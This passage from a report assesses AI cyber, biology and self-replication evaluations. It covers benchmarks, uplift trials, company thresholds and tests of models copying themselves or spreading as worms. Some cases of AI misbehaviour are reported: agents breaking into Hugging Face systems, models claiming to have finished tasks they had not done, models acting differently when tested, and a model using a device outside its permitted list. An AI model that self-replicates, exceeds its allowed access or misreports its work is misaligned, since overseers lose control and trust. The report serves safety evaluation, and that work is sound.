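Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete these challenges. The simple prompts make this a reasonable inference, but the researchers ran the agent themselves, and novices might stop earlier or fail to notice a frozen process. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so the figures for that run understate the time and money needed to start from scratch.

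### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker who wants to use an unknown flaw in a program must find it and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each ability and reached different conclusions about the two.

The improvement in exploits was clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, the later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some doubts about Mythos Preview arose because people had compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier version, which was about equally capable, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

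The evidence on finding flaws was much harder to interpret. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

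Results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already used other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Even so, being better at one component can make the other more useful. A model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which probably helps explain why the curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare saw relatively few false alarms from Mythos Preview. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks also reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A test that rated each flaw separately would miss that danger.

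### Parts and wholes in the same two models

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the clearest comparison of single skills with complete operations. Irregular tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on well-defined single tasks and on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long operations in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from mistakes.

| Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
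|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Complete scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Sol scored near the maximum on single network tasks but completed only about a quarter of its scenario attempts. Astra failed 41% of its scenario attempts despite perfect scores in two groups. Its higher completion rate on the scenarios may come partly from greater reliability on single steps.

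Some of the remaining failures may not be composition failures. Both models failed about half of the evasion tasks, so in a scenario that requires evasion, a model may fail because it lacks that component, however well it combines the others.

Progress on complete scenarios was fast. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, according to results that Epoch AI collected. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% and Mythos Preview 29.2%. Less than a year after Gemini 3 Pro, Astra reached 59% and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

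Irregular also tested the models on challenges using real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with strong protections throughout.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

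OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion about hardened targets. Its rules for dangerous capabilities have a High level, which it had assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Critical level above that. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

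OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. The first covers two components of an attack, and is met if a model can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is met if a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of complete attack on hardened targets.

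The evidence in the announcement mainly supports the first. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra did much better than Sol on it. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws to break through the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Irregular switched off that barrier in its own browser test, so Astra succeeded there at only part of what a real attacker would need to do.

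OpenAI does not say how much direction the experts gave, which matters because the first condition excludes human intervention. Still, combining several flaws into a working attack on a protected browser is a demanding composite task, though it is only one stage in attacking an organisation. OpenAI released Astra two days later. The accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level.

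### Zero Energy

AISI's most recent range, Zero Energy, is a harder test of complete attacks. Its designers built a company network with stronger security and had the design reviewed. They planted no route for an attacker, so nobody had divided the attack into steps in advance, and a model had to discover which steps would work as well as carry them out. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to test whether models could find and exploit a path of their own.

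AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

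Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Sol's failures did not indicate how close the next models would come, although its scores on Irregular's single tasks had been high. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so a flawless score may overstate its ability.

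AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests, so the results measure what the models can do without them. Members of the public who use the models with safeguards should get much less help with hacking. Safeguards offer less protection on open models, because anyone can download these models and remove the safeguards. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

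### Networks without defenders

AISI stresses that its spring ranges had no active defenders. A model faced no consequences for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Zero Energy had better protection, but no security team was monitoring it either.

Testing on an unwatched network is a serious limit because evasion is the one skill in Irregular's tests that barely changed between Sol and Astra. A model can score perfectly on such a network even if defenders would have caught it halfway through. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone also leave out the help AI can give defenders. They recommend adding people who can detect and counter the attack, although this makes a test more expensive and its result dependent on how skilled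 those people are. In spring 2026, AISI was planning ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

Some evidence from outside the ranges came about by accident. Before Astra's release, OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of component tests on exploiting known flaws, when they broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later simulated similar conditions, with decoy targets and without its usual safeguards. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The break-in shows that agents can succeed against a live system, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often they would succeed against an organisation that was trying to stop them.

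## Biology tests and finished laboratory work

By early 2025, AI models could outscore most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. That summer, researchers gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete a series of molecular biology tasks. The novices who could use the leading AI models were no more likely to finish the main tasks than those who had only the internet.

The written questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers experiments that have gone wrong. Each question offers several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Experts answer about 22% of the questions correctly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

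Answering such questions is only one part of laboratory work. A person also has to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep samples free of contamination and recognise whether cells look healthy. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practising or watching someone else and is hard to convey in a written answer. A laboratory trial therefore tests the model and the person together.

### The Active Site trial

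*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests.

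The participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

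The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Together they model the main path for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials that did not combine into anything dangerous. They mainly wanted to know how many people in each group would succeed at all three tasks.

| Task | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
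| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The rounded percentages follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence.

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least as large as the AI group's about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5% of the other group, and this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025). That second result is suggestive but not conclusive, because it leaves out everyone who gave up and the researchers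 tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

### Ahead at almost every step

Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to meeting its final standard. A larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA.

That count overstates the evidence because the steps overlap. Anyone who completes the last step of a task also counts at every earlier one, so an early lead can carry through the rest. The result is closer to four pieces of evidence, one for each task, than to 22. It also depends on how the researchers divided the tasks into steps. In the virus task, the AI group was ahead at the steps they monitored, but the two groups were level at about 13% at a separate halfway mark.

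In the DNA task, the AI group's lead disappeared when the full standard for success was applied. In that group, 22 people made at least one piece of DNA that was correct or nearly so, compared with 18 in the internet group. Success required two pieces without any errors, which only 12 people in the AI group made, compared with 14 in the internet group.

AI seems to have helped more with starting this task than with finishing it. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no better at requesting the right ones. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. A novice who can't recognise these mistakes reaches the next step sooner but fails there.

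The core sequence also required success at all three tasks, so a gain in one could easily fail to increase the number of people who completed it. The AI group had 11 more people who could grow cells than the internet group. But only 12 people in the AI group could assemble the DNA, so no more than 12 could complete the sequence.

The trial was less like an end-to-end test than its main result suggests. The researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants didn't have to use what they had assembled earlier. They also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. Most participants failed because they couldn't do one of the components, so the trial hardly tested whether they could combine the components into one project. A real project would also require that, so there is reason to expect even fewer completions outside the trial.

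### What nine completions can rule out

So few people finished that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise completion to about 12%. It would miss a tripling of the odds, which would raise completion to about 17%, roughly a quarter of the time.

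The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. Four of the 77 people finished, so the true completion rate for similar novices using those models for eight weeks is probably between 2% and 13%, which rules out anything close to 40%.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence was similar, at 1.3. The estimated chance that AI helps with a typical task was 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight because they chose it after low completion rates had weakened the one they planned, but it is a fairer summary than "no effect".

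The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence about whether AI helped, since those who were struggling may have asked it more questions.

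Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Better training or tools built around the models might have helped the participants. The models are now well over a year old. GPT-5, the newest one that most participants had time to use, arrived six weeks into the trial.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe their answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

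| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These are median forecasts for completing the core sequence. The virologists know the work best, but their forecast was furthest from the actual result. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques are for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

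The forecasters overestimated the novices as well as the AI. Someone who believes that 30% of novices can do this work with the internet alone will think that many people have the practical skills even without AI. In the trial, far fewer than 30% of novices succeeded with the internet alone.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. But they did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate in a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

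### Lessons for running such trials

In a post for METR about lessons from the trial, one of its researchers first raises the problem of speed. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and developers launched four leading models while the trial was running. He suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. In the meantime, a company could release a model and tighten its safeguards if a trial later showed that they were too weak. As he acknowledges, this works only for releases that a company can reverse, which excludes models that people have already downloaded.

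Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. But it took four people more than a year. Trials of whether AI helps experts design something new would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

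He also warns that such a trial doesn't separate what a model can do from how well people use it. The result goes out of date if users improve or if someone builds better tools around the same model. Finally, he advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because building and testing them can take months.

### Large gains on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was between three and four times as high as without AI.

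On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which the Active Site participants could also use, so newer models do not explain the difference between the two studies. The difference more likely comes from the physical work and the need to get a series of steps right. The participants and tasks also differed, and only ten people answered the short questions, each answering some with AI and some without.

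The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%. As in RAND's cyber trial, the person was sometimes the weaker part of the pair. On such tasks, an uplift study can understate how much the model could help a user who trusted it more or knew when to trust it.

AI made no clear difference on the long virology task, one of the tests with the most steps. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. This resembles the laboratory result, but Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Because of these problems, the result can't show that AI stops helping when a task gets longer.

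### Two thresholds and a set of strong scores

AI companies have to decide on safeguards without waiting for an eight-week trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, bases this decision on tests of knowledge, planning and design, and uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as teams with expert support, to produce new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

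The component scores were high:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 48.3%, and the expert average was 22.1%.
- On two long virology tasks done on a computer, it scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1, slightly above Opus 4.6. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.
- On a test of predicting and designing biological sequences, its average put it in the top quarter of 57 skilled people, though below the best of them.

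One further design test set two conditions, and the model could meet either of them but could not reliably meet both at once.

Anthropic found it hard to be confident about CB-1 and applied the corresponding protections anyway. It judged that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2. The high scores provided little evidence about CB-2 because they came mostly from tasks with a known answer or a clear target. The evidence against CB-2 came from people who had tried to use the model for complete plans.

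More than a dozen specialists tested the model across the whole process of developing a weapon and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic would have counted the ratings as a meaningful sign of CB-2 if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4.

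The experts praised the model for condensing weeks of reading across several fields into one session. Several thought it helped most in the fields they knew least, though one pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors there. They mainly criticized it for proposing complicated approaches when simple ones would work. It also stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and it tended to elaborate on a user's bad idea instead of objecting to it.

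These are failures of judgement about a whole plan, and a test that scores each piece of knowledge separately would miss them. In another trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they rated the results as similar to those with earlier models.

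### How one mistake can ruin a plan

Anthropic also asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders scored each protocol out of 96. They also checked 18 critical points where a single mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

Strong answers elsewhere can't make up for a critical failure, although they can make up for ordinary lost marks. A bread recipe can specify the right flour, kneading and oven temperature, but if it calls for mixing the yeast with boiling water, a baker who follows it exactly will kill the yeast and the bread won't rise.

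| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best written with Opus 4.6.

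The average number of failures can fall by a third without producing a single flawless protocol. Suppose an author gets each of the 18 critical points right with the same probability p, independently of the others, so the chance of getting all of them right is p¹⁸. An average of 6.6 failures corresponds to p = 63%, which gives a flawless protocol 0.03% of the time. An average of 4.3 corresponds to p = 76% and a flawless protocol 0.7% of the time. That chance is more than twenty times higher, but a success among 12 attempts is still unlikely.

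The same formula suggests that complete success could come quickly once the components are reliable enough. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable. That average corresponds to 90% reliability at each point, which would produce a flawless protocol about 15% of the time. At 96% reliability, about half of protocols would be flawless. These figures illustrate the pattern and are not forecasts, because real mistakes aren't independent and one misunderstanding can cause several.

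The comparison between models is also less certain than it looks from the averages. The groups were small, and the older Opus 4.5 appeared to do better than Opus 4.6. All participants had 16 hours to work, but those with Opus 4.5 could spread them over four days instead of three. The protocols from the five runs without a person were about as good as those that people wrote with the model, so poor use of the model by the participants probably doesn't explain the failures.

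A written protocol can lead an evaluator to underestimate or overestimate what someone could do in a laboratory. People in a laboratory can notice a failure, look for the cause and try again, while these protocols were written without feedback from an experiment. But even a perfect protocol still has to be carried out. Anthropic stresses that this procedure is difficult even for experts, and the Active Site trial shows how often beginners fail at much more ordinary work.

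### A judgement that became less clear

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

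The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise about protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with a person skilled at using AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

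Anthropic took this to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is possible, but six teams is a very small sample. If expertise made no difference and the teams finished in random order, the generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not directly measure how specialists or generalists would have done without it. Nobody carried out the plans that the teams produced.

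In a separate trial, five teams of three developed catastrophic scenarios. Each team included a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The components of the plans had improved further, and the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic said it placed the model below CB-2 mainly because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors.

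The threshold had also changed. In April, CB-2 referred to "significantly" helping a capable group. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this could already apply to many models that merely made such a group more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise need to recruit. The new definition is more precise, but a useful assistant can more easily stay below it. Materially improving an expert team's chances comes close to the April wording, so the two verdicts of "not crossed" are based on slightly different standards.

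Anthropic restricted the model despite the verdict. It released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that pass requests about advanced biology research to a weaker model. Only vetted users would get the full biological abilities of Mythos 5. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* argues that companies are already making important decisions in the grey area below a threshold, and proposes warning levels based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Such levels would give component tests a clear purpose, because a model that removes one bottleneck could trigger a precaution even if nobody has yet completed a dangerous plan with it.

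Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic again judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace rare expert talent.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, only three of whom assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. It also had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups access to the model to assess other risks.

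The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. It allowed the model a million tokens, worth about $50, for a sequence-design task on which people could spend two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview the same allowance in April. The reviewers noted that very large budgets help models on difficult tasks, and that scores on this task still seemed to have room to rise. They asked Anthropic to increase the allowance, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current limit another way.

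## Self-replication tested in pieces

Evaluators have tested hacking and laboratory work both in parts and as complete tasks. *RepliBench*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2025, tests only the parts of autonomous replication to measure how close models are to it. Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Copies running in many places might be very hard to remove.

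### Four abilities and twenty task families

AISI adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident back to everything that has to go wrong for it to happen. AISI started from a model that has replicated itself, worked backwards to four abilities it would need, and divided each ability until the pieces were small enough to test. This produced 20 task families. AISI reports 65 tasks in its text but 86 in one caption.

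One of the four abilities concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone needs in order to run it.

| Ability | What the model must do | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled system | Weak against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Strong at renting computers and making cryptocurrency payments, some success at persuading simulated people to give money, complete failure at an identity check |
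| Replicating onto new computers | Set up working copies of itself | Weak |
| Persistence | Keep its access and stay out of human control for long periods | Weak |

AISI tested the abilities separately because it wanted evidence for one claim, that a model cannot replicate. If every ability on the list is necessary, a model that lacks one of them will fail, and evaluators can find that out without joining the tasks together. AISI did not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate. It left realistic end-to-end tests to future work and warned that the complexity of real computer systems makes such tests hard to build.

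### Missing components and untested joints

AISI tested seven leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, according to the *RepliBench* page on TakeOverBench, an independent site that tracks dangerous capabilities. The best model had a better than even chance of solving a task within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. When AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 of the 20.

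Allowing ten attempts makes this a generous measure. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which passes 50% when p is about 7%. If a chain needs four such tasks, a model with that p would complete it about once in 42,000 runs with one attempt at each task, and about 7% of the time with ten attempts at each. The component scores don't show which steps allow retries. A model can probably retry a rental form as often as needed, but a failed attempt to get past a security system might alert someone and end the effort.

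In April 2025 the models failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up copies that would last, so a chain that needed those steps would have failed there. Whether models can connect the steps matters more once they can do each one. Suppose a model earns money in one task and rents a computer in another, but the second task starts with money already in the account. The model could score 100% on both tasks without ever paying with the money it earned, so the tasks would not test whether it can use the result of one step as the input to the next.

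Some RepliBench tasks do require the model to combine steps. In one family, the model has to place copies of itself across a network, and the test then checks whether a copy can do the same. This family belongs to one of the groups where models did badly, so part of what looks like a missing component may be a composition failure inside that component.

Other failures may not reflect a lack of ability. AISI saw models report that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, skip parts that seemed unethical, or stop early. These runs count as failures, but they are weaker evidence that a model can't replicate, because it might do better if someone trained away its reluctance.

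### Scores later in 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 task families over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

However, an average is the wrong number for AISI's argument, because the lowest scores matter most for a claim of inability. An average of 64% could come from a model that always passes seven of the 11 evaluations and always fails the other four, or from a model that passes each evaluation 64% of the time. Only the first model lacks any components, although the second is unreliable at all of them. AISI's results by ability group show that scores were still uneven in the third quarter of 2025, when the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep access to them.

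AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests on all subjects for written reasoning about deliberately doing badly. It found none, although a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

These scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. TakeOverBench lists a top score of 68% but had gone 13 months without an update.

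### Tests of the whole

A month before RepliBench appeared, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) described an end-to-end test. The researchers told each of 32 AI systems to create a separate, working copy of itself on another machine, and counted a run as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Two succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

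This seems to contradict the component tests, in which stronger models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could do only a few of the important replication tasks. Pan and colleagues suspect that those companies didn't get the best performance out of their models. That may be part of the explanation, but the complete task was also easier in some respects than the companies' separate tasks, as an end-to-end test can be when the evaluators supply the difficult parts. Pan and colleagues supplied the login details for a simplified access system on their own local network, whereas DeepMind's tasks involved a commercial cloud service and OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet. The models that Pan and colleagues tested also had access to their own weights and didn't need money.

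To tell whether weak elicitation or an easier task explains the difference in results, someone would have to run the same models with the same scaffold on both sets of tasks. Pan and colleagues mostly used models with publicly available weights, because a copied agent that relies on a company's server stops working when the company turns the server off.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a harder version in which agents had to break into a vulnerable computer before they could set up a copy there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%. A larger model from the previous Qwen generation succeeded in 6% to 19%.

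Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The 81% is not the chance that Opus 4.6 could copy itself, because the test didn't require it to obtain its own weights, the first ability on AISI's list. That ability hardly matters for Qwen, since anyone can download its weights.

Palisade also built a simulator that used its measured speeds and success rates to project how copies might spread. Starting from Opus, the simulated copies reached 13,000 in 12 hours, doubling roughly every 53 minutes. The projection assumes an endless supply of targets as easy as those in the test. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that the largest models are far too big to spread like an ordinary computer worm, a program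 that copies itself from machine to machine. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would also attract attention.

Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions built a prototype worm that uses an AI model to choose its attacks and runs the model on the computers it takes over. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts its success rates at about 80% for finding weaknesses, 53% for exploiting them and 88% for copying itself. He multiplies these to get about 37% for a complete attack. That figure is correct for one attempt if each rate counts only the cases that got through the previous stage. If the researchers measured the stages on different sets of targets, multiplying assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the odds at the next.

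Even if the 37% figure is correct, it could both overstate the worm's own ability and understate how far it could spread. The researchers gave the worm ready-made tools for the copying stage, which account for part of its 88% success rate there. When one copy failed against a target, other copies could try again, but the 37% is the rate for a single attempt.

### Small models on cheap devices

The clearest report of a composition failure in self-replication comes from Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman started a worm on one of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto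 everyday devices*, the only model with publicly available weights to complete every step was GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

The small models may have struggled with more than combining steps. In a separate test of setting up a model on a device, they succeeded 45% of the time at first, and up to 84% of the time when they left notes for later copies of themselves. Reaching seven more machines requires seven successful copies. Without retries, all seven would succeed about 0.4% of the time at the lower rate and about 30% of the time at the higher one. The two tests used different tasks, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how an unreliable component could account for much of the failure.

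The experiments also do not combine into one working replicator. In one, Anthropic split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a million tokens would take a month, and AISI's analysis of hacking tasks suggests that a model requires millions to do an hour of skilled human work. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that in the copying experiment, the model directing the process ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 could direct the whole process but did not fit on the devices, and the smaller models could not complete it.

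Anthropic's researchers acknowledge much of this. They left the target machines open without a login and call the result an upper bound. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Saxton tried a much smaller model on the cheap computer that controls some of his house. The model obeyed his three rules, then switched on a garage light that was not on its list of devices.

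Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the machines needed no password. The lack of passwords is a good reason to doubt that the success rate would hold outside the test. His objection to the instruction is weaker, because the experiment tested whether models could copy themselves, not whether they would choose to. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

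### Components a replicator can do without

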